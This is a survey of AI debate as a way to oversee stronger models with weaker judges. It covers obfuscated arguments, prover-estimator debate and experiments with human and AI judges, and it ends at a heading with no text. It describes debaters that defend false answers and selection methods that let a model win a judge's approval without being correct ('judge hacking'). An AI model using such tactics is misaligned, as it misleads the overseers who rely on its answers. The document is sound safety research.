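Cross-examination, a way of dealing with ambiguity, came out of earlier work at OpenAI. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues described that work in *Writeup* after experiments in the second half of 2019. Suppose Ruth says that the library locks a seat "when the booking starts". If Karl shows that two customers can click on the same seat, she says she meant the click. If he then shows that a click alone doesn't lock anything, she says she meant the payment. To prevent this, the organisers save a copy of each debater whenever it makes a statement, and the opponent can question the copy later. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it can't choose the convenient meaning. Karl can attack whichever meaning it commits to, and if its answer contradicts what Ruth says now, he can show Sam the contradiction. People can't be copied, so Barnes and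 Christiano suggested questioning a teammate who had read the debate only up to the original statement.

This works against a liar who knows where the weak point is and keeps moving it. In an obfuscated argument, Ruth can commit to all 100 steps at the start, and every copy of her will give the same answers, but Karl still won't know which step to attack.

Barnes and Christiano also changed how debaters choose the next claim to examine. They had been selecting at random which debater could choose, and a dishonest debater could keep returning to the same question so that the debate never ended. Under the new rule, a debater must give up a small part of their score to choose a claim. If only one debater is willing, that debater chooses. If both are, a random draw decides, and if neither is, the debate ends.

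Suppose Karl gains 10 points for exposing a false step and loses 0.1 for each choice he makes. In the seating dispute, he would lose 2 points for 20 choices and gain 10. In the 128-step argument, he would lose 0.7 points for seven choices and gain 0.08 on average, because he finds the false step only once in 128 attempts. Karl would rather stop, even though he is right. Ruth has no reason to give up points either, so the debate ends without Sam learning anything.

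The judge could then refuse to name a winner. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* includes this option in a proposed form of debate to limit the damage from obfuscated arguments. A debate stays undecided if neither side makes a complete and convincing case. This stops Ruth from earning a reward for her false argument. But Karl can also force a draw against a long, correct argument by insisting that it has a flaw he can't find, so that argument goes unrewarded too. The training runs in the same update gave the judge only two answers to choose from, so they didn't test how often debates would end undecided.

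Barnes and Christiano also changed how they score uncertainty. Suppose a step has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the liar says 99.99%. If the judge prefers whoever turned out closer, the liar wins 98 times out of 100. They therefore used a logarithmic scoring rule, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. In this example, the honest debater scores about 0.09 points more per step on average, because the liar loses so much in the other two cases.

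### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* goes further and makes stating probabilities one debater's whole job. The estimator, Karl, no longer has to find the wrong step. He says how likely each step is to be true, and the prover, Ruth, has to find a mistake in his probabilities. The paper appeared in 2025, and in July 2026 a revised version added three authors, who had found and corrected an error in its main theorem. The revised protocol goes like this:

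1. Ruth answers a question yes or no. Karl gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Ruth says whether Karl's probability is too low, about right or too high. She then splits the claim into a few subclaims and relies on a fixed rule for working out the claim from them.
3. Karl gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A trusted random draw selects a combination using Karl's probabilities, and the rule turns it into a yes or no for the claim. This tests whether his new probabilities fit his old one.
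5. Ruth picks a subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 with it, starting from the probability that Karl has just given it. After the last split, she again says whether his probability is too low or too high, and Sam decides whether the subclaim is true.

At each test Ruth receives

weight × s × (v − p)

and Karl loses the same amount. Here p is the probability Karl gave earlier. The value of v is 1 if the draw, or Sam at the end, makes the claim true, and 0 otherwise. If Ruth said "too low", s is 1, if she said "too high" it is −1, and if she said "about right" it is 0. So she gains only if Karl's probability was off and she named the right direction.

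The weights depend on a number ρ, which measures how easily small errors about the subclaims can overturn the claim. A small ρ means the argument is robust. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever Karl's probability of getting each subclaim wrong is at most ε, his probability of getting the whole claim wrong is at most ρ × ε. This must hold for every ε and however he combines his errors.

Sam's check has weight 1, and each earlier test has the weight of the next one divided by ρ. Ruth also gets a small reward at the start if a random draw using Karl's first probability matches her answer. With d splits, this reward is 1/ρ^(d+1).

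### The payoffs in two small cases

Ruth claims that the program can cope with opening night. The claim counts as true if the program passed at least two of her three load tests. It passed all three, and Sam can look up any one result.

To make the claim look false, Karl has to cast doubt on two tests. His best way to do this is to say that the program failed exactly two of the three, with each pair equally likely. In his account, each test then has a 2/3 chance of having failed. He has misjudged every subclaim by 2/3 and the claim by 1, so ρ is 1.5. With one split, the starting reward is 1/1.5², or 0.44, and the check on whether his probabilities fit has weight 0.67.

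| What Karl says | Starting reward | Do his probabilities fit? | Sam's check | Ruth's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim is true, and so are all three subclaims | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |
| The claim is false, but the program passed every test | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
| The claim is false, and the program failed every test | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The claim is false, and the program failed two tests, but he can't say which | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

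Karl loses whatever Ruth gains, so he does best by telling the truth. If he lies about the claim, he must either contradict himself when he reaches the tests or keep lying until Sam looks one up. The weights grow towards the end so that he loses more by this than he gained by lying earlier.

Ruth's false argument has 100 steps, which we can treat as a single split to keep the arithmetic short. Karl says that the claim has no chance of being true and that exactly one step is false, with each equally likely. That gives each step a 99% chance of being true. Ruth answered yes, so she gets no starting reward. Every random draw contains one false step and makes the claim false, so Karl's probabilities fit and she gains nothing from that check. She then picks a step and says that 99% is too low. She gains 0.01 if the step is true and loses 0.99 if it is false, which averages out to zero. Saying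 "too high" also earns her zero on average. If she had truthfully answered no, she would have kept the starting reward. Karl's admission that he can't find the error didn't help him in ordinary debate, but here it is enough to stop Ruth from gaining by her false argument.

But a dishonest Karl can say the same about a sound argument of 100 steps. Because every step is necessary, a 1% doubt about each can add up to complete doubt about the conclusion, so ρ is 100. Ruth earns only 0.01, when Sam finds that her chosen step is true. If the organisers set the weights for a ρ of 1.5, she gets this 0.01 instead of 0.44, which is hardly more than she would get for lying. If they set the weights for a ρ of 100, the theorem guarantees her only 0.0001.

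Repeatedly splitting the argument in half doesn't help. When both halves are necessary, each split has a ρ of 2, so seven splits have a combined ρ of 128. The number of debates needed to get a useful training signal grows in proportion to the combined ρ, so splitting a 128-step argument saves the organisers little work compared with checking every step.

Ruth is better off finding separate pieces of evidence, like the load tests. The paper's example is a claim that most studies find a drug effective. If two thirds of them do, critics would have to overturn about a quarter of the favourable studies to remove the majority, and ρ is 4 however many studies there are. The paper argues that judges should be suspicious of arguments that depend very precisely on many imprecise human judgements. This is reasonable for drug trials, but even a correct mathematical proof would fail if a single step were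 wrong. The paper also suggests that debaters could put mathematical subclaims into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and use debate for the rest.

The error in the 2025 version also concerned stability. That version limited Karl's error on each subclaim given that the earlier ones were true, whereas the revision limits his error on each subclaim by itself. In Karl's story about the sound argument, his error on each step by itself is only 1%. But the story also implies that if the first 99 steps are true, the last must be false, so his error on the last step, given the others, is 100%.

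### What the theorem guarantees

If Ruth can correctly answer every subclaim that may come up, and her argument is stable, being honest gives her an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), however much computing power Karl has. For any strategy Ruth uses, there is also a Karl with somewhat more computing power who limits her average reward to at most 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error that he can reduce by using more computation. This limit holds even if her argument is unstable or obfuscated.

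Together, these results mean that Ruth answers almost all questions correctly at equilibrium, as long as she has stable arguments for almost all of them and can fully answer those arguments. In this equilibrium, Ruth commits to a strategy first and Karl responds, which in training means updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover. The guarantee covers average rewards, so Sam can still get an individual case wrong.

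The proof that a suitable Karl exists starts with an estimator that assigns the same probability to every combination of answers. Whenever Ruth could use her strategy to distinguish his probabilities from the truth, they are adjusted, and after a limited number of adjustments she no longer can. Each adjustment uses the true answers, so nobody could run this procedure on a question they can't already answer. Training would have to find a good estimator some other way. The bound on Karl's computation also includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. Karl could describe his doubts about 100 steps in a sentence because they were all alike, but in general Ruth has to keep her splits small.

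A commenter on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), an online forum post summarising the protocol, asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is but the estimator doesn't. Irving replied that the two must be the same model or similar ones. He expects that a stronger prover would make arguments the estimator can't defend against. So the judge can be at level n, but the estimator has to be at level n+1, like the prover, and an organisation that saved money by letting Sam do Karl's job would lose the guarantee.

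Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, asked about judges who consistently rate unpleasant claims as less likely. Ruth could word her subclaims so that Sam's answers to them are inconsistent with each other. Karl would then lose either by contradicting Sam or by contradicting himself. Irving agreed that systematic bias is a big issue and said solving it might require other protocols.

### Is this a practical problem yet?

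In the same discussion, Barnes said she was impressed by the formal work but didn't think it should change many minds about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. In her view, the new protocol doesn't solve the examples from 2020. A judge could always have avoided approving false arguments by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but the hard part was accepting the honest ones that look the same. Jacob Pfau, who works on debate with Irving, thought that people who worried about obfuscation should still see the result as significant, because it protects against false arguments and leaves only the risk of rejecting true ones.

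How much this loss matters depends on how often an honest debater has a compact and stable argument. Barnes thinks it is easy to find cases where the debater has none, and gives the example of unsupervised translation, in which a model learns to translate without seeing any translated examples. The model might translate a sentence correctly but have no evidence that a judge could follow. But she also acknowledges that such cases may be rare, that her recipe might not work for every claim, and that the honest physics debaters might have won with more independent lines of evidence.

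In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models with a version of the protocol. They used small Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to answer questions about long passages, and stronger commercial models checked the final subclaims. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% without clearly rising, and the prover's average reward stayed near or below zero. The prover's subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Guan and Hou blame a structural mismatch between the incentives in the theory and the way this kind of training changes a model. Their results don't establish this, because the prover barely changed, which could just as easily happen if the models were too small or the rewards too noisy. The experiment also provides very little evidence about obfuscation, because the debates were shallow and included no deliberately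 hidden flaws. It does show that the protocol can be hard to train even when its incentives are good in theory.

Some researchers were never very worried about obfuscated arguments. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team at the time, said in an online reply that he didn't understand why they had changed so many people's minds. He saw no good reason to have believed that debate would scale indefinitely, and he didn't expect the problem to be a big obstacle for a while on some of the tasks he cared about most, such as alignment research. A commenter in the 2023 discussion of *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI's plan for supervising much stronger systems, thought debate was unlikely to scale without major new ideas, in large part because of obfuscated arguments. But they saw little sign yet that the problem would affect systems only modestly better than people.

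Under both replies, debate could still be used across a few levels, even if it fails across many. But the lack of trouble in practice is weak evidence, because few experiments could have detected it. Irving wrote in 2025 that the studies since 2020 had lacked the statistical power to reveal obfuscation. He wanted more debates with human participants and more datasets designed to provoke the problem. Barnes argued for training judges well, having them study each case deeply, and testing whether they reach the right answer with very high reliability. Many experiments instead test whether debate beats some baseline by a statistically significant margin. That takes many cases, so each one has to be shallow and use few resources.

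## How accurate are weaker judges of stronger models?

In most experiments on debate, two debaters argue over a question with two possible answers, usually for about 1,000 words or less. The experimenters measure the judges' accuracy but don't use the verdicts for training. In some of these experiments the judges do almost as well as people who have seen all the evidence, and in others they would have done better without hearing any arguments. Much of the difference depends on why the judge is weaker.

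### A missing document or a missing skill

Sam has an information gap if he hasn't seen the server log, and Karl can close it by showing him the log. Showing Sam documents won't close a skill gap, such as not understanding locks.

An unaided judge that can't see the document can only guess, so it is right about half the time on a question with two answers. Almost any genuine quotation from the document helps. A judge that can see the whole problem usually already has an opinion about it, often a correct one. After hearing arguments, that judge can abandon a right answer as well as reach one.

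Experimenters like to give debaters documents that the judge can't see, because this information gap is easy to create and the right answer is easy to confirm. But success in these experiments is weak evidence that judges at level n will succeed when their debaters' advantage is better reasoning rather than more information.

### The record up to 2024

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), human debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team, argued about science-fiction stories that the human judges had not read. In each turn a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the software marked as genuine. Together, the two sides could quote at most 1.8% of an average story per round. The judges decided when to end the debate and lost a few points for every extra round.

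When the experts were human, the judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, which have only one expert. In 46% of the mistaken debate verdicts, the debater with the right answer had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In consultancy, 52% of the mistakes happened because the expert had obscured the relevant evidence. Michael and colleagues expect better debaters to make fewer such omissions, and better consultants to mislead judges this way more often. But when they replaced the human debaters with GPT-4, debate did no better than consultancy.

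In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from AI debaters on similar stories. Their strongest debater was GPT-4 Turbo, which chose the most persuasive of 16 drafts for each speech. The judge, either a person or another copy of GPT-4 Turbo, could not see the story.

| Judge | Alone | With consultancy | With debate |
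|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

When GPT-4 Turbo could read the story, it was right 92.5% of the time, so debate closed well over half the gap for AI judges. But the judge and the debaters were the same model, and the debaters' only advantage was being able to read the story. Khan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also say the method needs verified quotations, because without them a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story and the judge could not tell.

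Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested gaps in both ability and information between judges and debaters. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and the judges ranged from the much smaller Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro. The study used nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw.

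Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every task. When only the debaters could read an article, debate also made judges more accurate than answering alone, though letting them read the article helped more. When nothing was hidden, debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone. Kenton and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because developers train models to answer questions but rarely to judge debates.

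They also let the stronger model choose which answer to defend. When it argued alone, it was equally convincing whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. When it faced an opponent, the judge was slightly less likely to accept a right choice but much better at rejecting a wrong one. So even where debate barely improves accuracy, it can lead a judge to approve fewer confident mistakes.

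### What the critic must be able to do

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps a judge who can see the whole problem. They tested five pairs of models, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge. Three pairs worked on 976 programming-contest problems, and two worked on 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require working out a rule from a few example grids and applying it to a new one. The stronger model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and the judge decided whether it was correct. The baseline was open consultancy, which had no critic.

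The main measure was macro-F1, because a judge who approves everything can still be very accurate when most solutions are right. Macro-F1 is the average of two scores between 0 and 1, one for the wrong solutions and one for the right ones. The score for wrong solutions combines the share of them that the judge caught with the share of its rejections that were justified. The score for right solutions does the same with approvals. If 80 of Ruth's 100 functions work and Sam passes all 100, he is 80% accurate. But he scores 0.89 for the working functions and 0 for the broken ones, so his macro-F1 is only 0.44.

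The table shows how many points debate added to this 100-point score compared with open consultancy. It also shows how often the judge did its own checking in the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
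| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | code | +1.4, not significant | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2, not significant | 67% | 53% |

The third gain depends partly on the wording of the judge's instructions. It fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt, mostly because consultancy improved, and the researchers consider the lower figure more reliable.

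Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps if the critic is better at checking solutions than at producing them, and also better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The first condition held in all five pairs, including the two where debate brought no gain. In those two, the gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better. Karl may find bugs far more easily than he writes bug-free code, but he helps Sam only if he finds bugs that Sam would miss.

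The other condition is that the judge checks what the critic says. Suppose Karl tells Sam that the booking function fails if the customer asks for zero seats. Sam can trace what the code does with a zero, or he can write that Karl has raised a serious concern and reject the function. In the two pairs without a gain, the judges did much less checking of their own once they had a critic's opinion, and mostly summarised it. In the successful pairs they kept checking, often using something specific from the critic, such as an input that makes the program fail or an example grid that breaks the proposed rule. These specific objections serve the same purpose as verified quotations in the story experiments.

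The evidence for this second condition is weaker. In the successful pairs, the judge scored within three points of the critic, but a judge that simply copied the critic's opinion would have matched its score. In the other two pairs, copying would have gained almost nothing, because the critic was no better than the judge. The first condition alone could therefore explain all five results. Checking should matter most when the critic is lying, but the experiment hardly tested this because critics were free to agree with a solution they thought was right. Elasky and colleagues call their account a hypothesis, because they had only five pairs and in each pair either both conditions were met or neither was.

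Their results show that, at least for code, debate does more than give the judge extra text from a strong model, because adding a second consultant instead of a critic did not produce the same gain. The judges improved mostly by approving fewer wrong solutions, and nearly all of the improvement came from the critic's first statement.

Elasky and colleagues suspect that critics could also help with tasks that have no clear-cut test, such as finding a hidden confound in an experiment's design, but they didn't try this. A 2026 research note on reviewing research for sabotage found little or no benefit from debate.

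### Judges who start with the wrong belief

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) studied judges whose beliefs point them towards the wrong answer. For example, someone who thinks that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed will probably believe that American policy in the 1970s supported early research into them, when it actually restricted an existing market. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements like these, each with one true and one false, on ten scientific and technological topics.

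Each participant chose between two statements and said how confident they were. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, in which each side had three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. About half of the participants started with a false belief about the general topic. In all, 507 people took part in five versions of the experiment, and each person judged only one dispute.

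When people answered the same question before and after a debate, the debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% (38 of 92 people) to 57.6% (53 of 92), a statistically significant improvement. With a single consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change. In another version, people read a debate and then answered a related question about the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing.

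Even after the gain, the judges were right only 57.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. With 92 people, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so the judges may have done no better than chance. The debate group also happened to start ten points below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. The experiment gives reasonable evidence that debate can undo some of the harm of a false belief, but 58% accuracy is too low for Sam to decide whether to ship the code.

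An organisation could do better by acting only on confident verdicts. Among the people who judged debates, including those who later discussed them in groups, 61.3% were right. This rose to 75% among those whose confidence was at least 85 out of 100, but only 27.6% of judgements were that confident. Khan and colleagues found a stronger effect in debates about stories hidden from the judges. People who were at least 75% confident were right 94% of the time, and they were that confident in 65% of cases. Combining several judges' answers also helped. When Carro and colleagues grouped people's answers and gave more weight to confident votes, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Having people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy further.

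*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) supports the result with human judges and a larger sample, comparing 448 debates with 448 consultancies on claims about COVID-19. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Judges with mainstream beliefs lost 7.5 points after talking to a consultant, even though they had started with the right belief.

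Carro and colleagues showed the same debates to AI judges, and the results varied from model to model:

| AI judge | Before the debate | After the debate | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | no |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | no |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | no |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | no |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | yes |

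Every model in the table except the small Gemma was far more accurate after the debate than the human judges were, although the paper's title could suggest that people are the better judges. The larger models had probably learned most of the facts in training, so the debate added little. Gemma answered correctly in almost three quarters of cases before the debate, but the debate reduced its accuracy to the level of chance.

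The AI judges got their false beliefs from their instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right statement in 3.5% of cases before the debate and 20.2% after it, while Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. These figures are hard to interpret because the judges had instructions to answer from the assigned point of view but also to give it up if the arguments were strong enough. A judge that didn't change its mind may just have been following instructions.

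In panels of three AI judges that were all copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who was right when the majority was wrong gave in 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for a judge who was wrong when the majority was right. Forcing these panels to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels of seven made up of different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The judges in these panels also had different personas, so it isn't clear whether the mix of models or the personas caused the improvement.

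### Confirmation bias

The judges in these debates didn't know which answer the AI itself favoured. In ordinary supervision, the judge usually does know, because the AI has already given its answer. Knowing the AI's answer encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes.

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants first estimated how likely each of two answers was to be correct. They then saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew to be correct "most of the time, but not all of the time", and gave new estimates. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave their last estimates. Half of them also received a list of suggested research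 questions, written by GPT-4 to help them check its answer.

People with the list were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%, which is not a significant difference. GPT-4 itself was right 75% of the time, so people would have done about as well by accepting its answer as they did by spending 20 minutes researching each question. After their research, people in both groups were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. The research helped somewhat, because their confidence rose more for right answers than for wrong ones.

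The participants' explanations suggest why. Many had found nothing that contradicted GPT-4 and took this as a sign that it was right. Suppose Ruth says the library locks seats, and Sam reads about the library for 20 minutes without finding anything against her claim. This should make him more confident only if he would probably have found a problem had there been one, and he wouldn't have known where to look. GPT-4's suggested research questions didn't help much either. For the twelve questions it had got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

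Recchia and colleagues also think that simple trust explains an earlier success. In a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, people who could talk to a language model did better than either people or the model alone. They might have done so by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. Suppose there are 100 questions with two options each. Sam knows the answers to 30 and guesses the rest, so he gets about 65 right. The model gets 70 right, including 20 of the 30 that Sam knows. If Sam answers his 30 and copies the model on the other 70, he gets 30 + 50 = 80, which is more than either got alone, without assessing a single argument. This strategy no longer improves on the model's score once the model also knows everything that Sam knows.

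In the factual-knowledge part of Bowman's data, people who answered correctly had shorter conversations with the model, and those who didn't talk to it at all did best. This fits the explanation, but it would also happen if people talked longer about harder questions.

A judge should therefore have to be right more often than someone who always believes the AI. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using any oversight method had beaten open consultancy with a leading model. In their own preliminary study, GPT-3.5 alone was right on 75% of the questions. People who could chat with it were right on 69%, and those who also saw a one-turn debate were right on 73%. They did not test debates with several turns, so their results provide little evidence about whether a longer exchange would help.

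### Letting the experts settle it themselves

If weak judges do best when they believe the experts, it might be better for the experts to sort out the disagreement before the judge gets involved. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested a procedure based on human mediation:

1. Two strong models answer a question separately. If they disagree, each gives its argument.
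2. Each model reads the other's argument and looks for the crux, the particular premise or step that causes the disagreement.
3. Each says how confident it is, then keeps its answer or adopts the other one, and writes a new argument.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until they agree, or for at most five turns.
5. The judge reads the whole exchange and gives an answer.

Ruth and Karl might find that their argument about the booking function depends entirely on whether the server runs version 3 or version 4 of the library. If Ruth then sees that it runs version 3, she can say under this procedure that Karl is right, whereas in a debate she would still have to defend her code.

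Jiang and colleagues used difficult multiple-choice questions, mostly at graduate level. They kept the 620 cases in which two strong models disagreed and exactly one of them was right. GPT-4o argued with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. These were the average results:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
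| Judge reads both experts' separate arguments | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Always believing the stronger expert | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution clearly beat debate, which did no better than choosing between the two experts at random. Always believing the stronger expert would have been more accurate than either method, but the judge would need to know which expert was stronger. The researchers therefore ran a second test in which each expert was right about half the time, so that the judge couldn't gain by always siding with the same one. Disagreement resolution beat debate in 11 of 12 comparisons, with a simple average of 59% against 42%, so the experts moved towards the truth more often than away from it.

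The judge contributed almost nothing to this. The experts agreed in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini accepted 605 of the 607 answers they agreed on. The procedure helps the weakest judges because it leaves the decision to the experts. Gemma-3-4B can repeat the answer that two quantum chemistry experts agree on, even though it can't follow their argument.

With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the experts, disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points on average for the weakest judges, but fell behind it by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger groups. A capable judge can use the objections in a debate to work out which side is right. Once the experts have agreed, the judge sees that one of them has conceded and has nobody left to explain what might be wrong with the shared answer. If one expert wrongly persuades the other, the judge would have to overrule both of them to get the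 answer right.

Jiang and colleagues offer a proof that their procedure beats debate for weak enough judges if the experts are well calibrated, meaning confident when they are right and doubtful when they are wrong. They score calibration by the squared difference between an expert's stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. The published scores, weighted by how often each situation occurred, average between 0.24 and 0.27 for each of the four experts. An expert who always said 50% would score 0.25. The proof guarantees nothing unless the score is below 0.125, so it probably doesn't explain why the procedure worked.

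Disagreement resolution also depends on experts who want to find the right answer. Jiang and colleagues assume this, and say that debate is just as vulnerable to a dishonest model. But debate at least gives someone a reason to keep objecting. In disagreement resolution, Karl stops objecting if he believes Ruth's lie, and the two can agree immediately if the same wrong answer would benefit them both. The procedure may be a good way to get answers from experts who are trustworthy but fallible, but it does much less to supervise experts who might be dishonest.

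### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Type of gap | Judge | Baseline | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | information | people | consultancy | 74% to 84%, no gain with GPT-4 debaters |
| Khan and colleagues | information | people | consultancy | 78% to 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | information | GPT-4 Turbo | consultancy | 54% to 76% |
| Kenton and colleagues | information | weaker models | judge alone | debate helps |
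| Kenton and colleagues | skill | weaker models | judge alone | little or no gain |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | knowledge | people | own answer before the debate | 63.2% to 70.1% |
| Elasky and colleagues | skill | weaker models | open consultancy | gains of 7 to 16 points in three pairs, none in two |
| Carro and colleagues | knowledge | people | own answer before the debate | 41.3% to 57.6% |
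| Carro and colleagues | general ability | AI models | own answer before the debate | from a 6-point gain to a 25-point loss |
| Recchia and colleagues | knowledge | people | believing GPT-4 (75%) | 73% with research suggestions, 74% without |
| Jiang and colleagues | skill | weaker models | debate | 49.2% to 62.1% with disagreement resolution |

The disagreement comes mainly from differences in what the debaters can give the judge. Genuine quotations provide the missing information when the judge lacks a document, but to help a judge who lacks skill, the debaters have to turn their better understanding into something the judge can check, such as an input that crashes a program. This is possible only for some tasks, and it requires a critic who notices things that the judge doesn't.

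How much a judge can gain from a good argument also depends on how accurate it already is. People who are right 41% of the time have much more room to improve than a model that is right 93% of the time. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the capability gap is neither very small nor very large. In their experiment, debate helped people but not Claude Sonnet 4, which may be too close to the debaters in capability, or the small open models, which may be too weak to follow them. They call this explanation tentative because they didn't vary the gap directly and because people differ from AI models in many other ways.

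The choice of baseline explains much of the remaining differences between studies. Debate can fairly easily beat a consultant who has to defend the wrong answer half the time. A strong model that gives its own best answer is much harder to beat, and only Elasky and colleagues' three successful pairs clearly did so. Debate can therefore look useful in one study and useless in another even if the judges are equally good.

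## What does more time to argue change?

Extra time can go to the debaters' private thinking, to their speeches or to the judge. In the experiments so far, extra preparation has sometimes helped judges when both sides argued, and has often misled them when only one side did. Extra turns and longer speeches have mattered much less than the theory of debate suggests.

### Choosing the best of many drafts

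Experimenters often give a debater more thinking time through best-of-N sampling. The model writes N versions of a speech, a scorer estimates how persuasive each would be, and the debater delivers the highest-scoring one. The judge still reads only one speech, so the debater thinks for longer without saying more. This extra thinking makes Ruth better at predicting what Sam will believe, but it doesn't teach her more about the code.

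In the 2024 story debates, Khan and colleagues tested best-of-N, which selects the best of several drafts, with up to 32 drafts. Judges became more accurate as both debaters chose from more drafts, because the selection helped the debater with the right answer more than the one with the wrong answer. In consultancy, the selection helped wrong consultants more, and judges became less accurate. Khan and colleagues suggest that their models already argued well for right answers, so extra drafts mainly let them find deceptive ways to defend wrong ones. For GPT-4 Turbo, the benefit levelled off at about 16 drafts. Kenton and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks and found that best-of-N made little difference to judge accuracy.

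Both studies gave the debaters two fixed answers to argue about. In 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment studied what happens when the proposer can also choose its answer to please the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. That is over 52,000 texts per problem, at a cost of about $500. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, then judged whether each solution was correct. It answered in one word, and the score was the probability it gave to "yes".

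A critic changes which solution the proposer should choose. Suppose Ruth has two versions of her function. Sam gives the first a score of 0.9 on its own, but only 0.2 after seeing Karl's most damaging critique of it. He gives the second 0.7 on its own and 0.6 after Karl's most damaging critique of that version. Without Karl, Ruth would submit the first version, but if she knows Karl will reply, she submits the second. Arcadia Alignment calculated these choices for different values of N and measured how often the chosen solution was correct.

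The main test used 28 problems, including programming contest tasks, ARC-AGI-1 grid puzzles and mathematical proofs in Lean. The researchers picked problems that Sonnet solved in more than 5% but no more than 60% of attempts.

With no critic, more selection led the judge to approve more of the chosen programming solutions, but fewer of the chosen solutions were correct. This is judge hacking, or winning the judge's approval by means other than being correct. On the grid puzzles, however, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points, so a weak judge can sometimes help select better answers.

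Adding a critique reduced judge hacking on the programming problems and the proofs. Adding a rebuttal from the proposer improved results further on the programming problems and the puzzles, but it made the chosen proofs less accurate and the judge more likely to approve them. The trends were similar on a second set of 30 problems, which the researchers picked at random from those Sonnet sometimes solved.

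Giving the critic more drafts made no measurable difference overall. On five of the ten programming problems, a critic with more drafts did better because it was more likely to find an input that made the solution fail. On another problem, no draft contained a real counterexample, and choosing the most persuasive draft made the result worse. Arcadia Alignment doesn't conclude that better critics are useless, because the estimates were too noisy to reveal a small benefit and the proposers may not have been trying hard enough to fool the judge.

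A quick follow-up analysis of the same data found that averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques improved accuracy a lot, while picking the most damaging critique added very little in most settings. Sam might likewise learn more from the average effect of ten ordinary reviews than from the most alarming one.

### A winning critique with the wrong number

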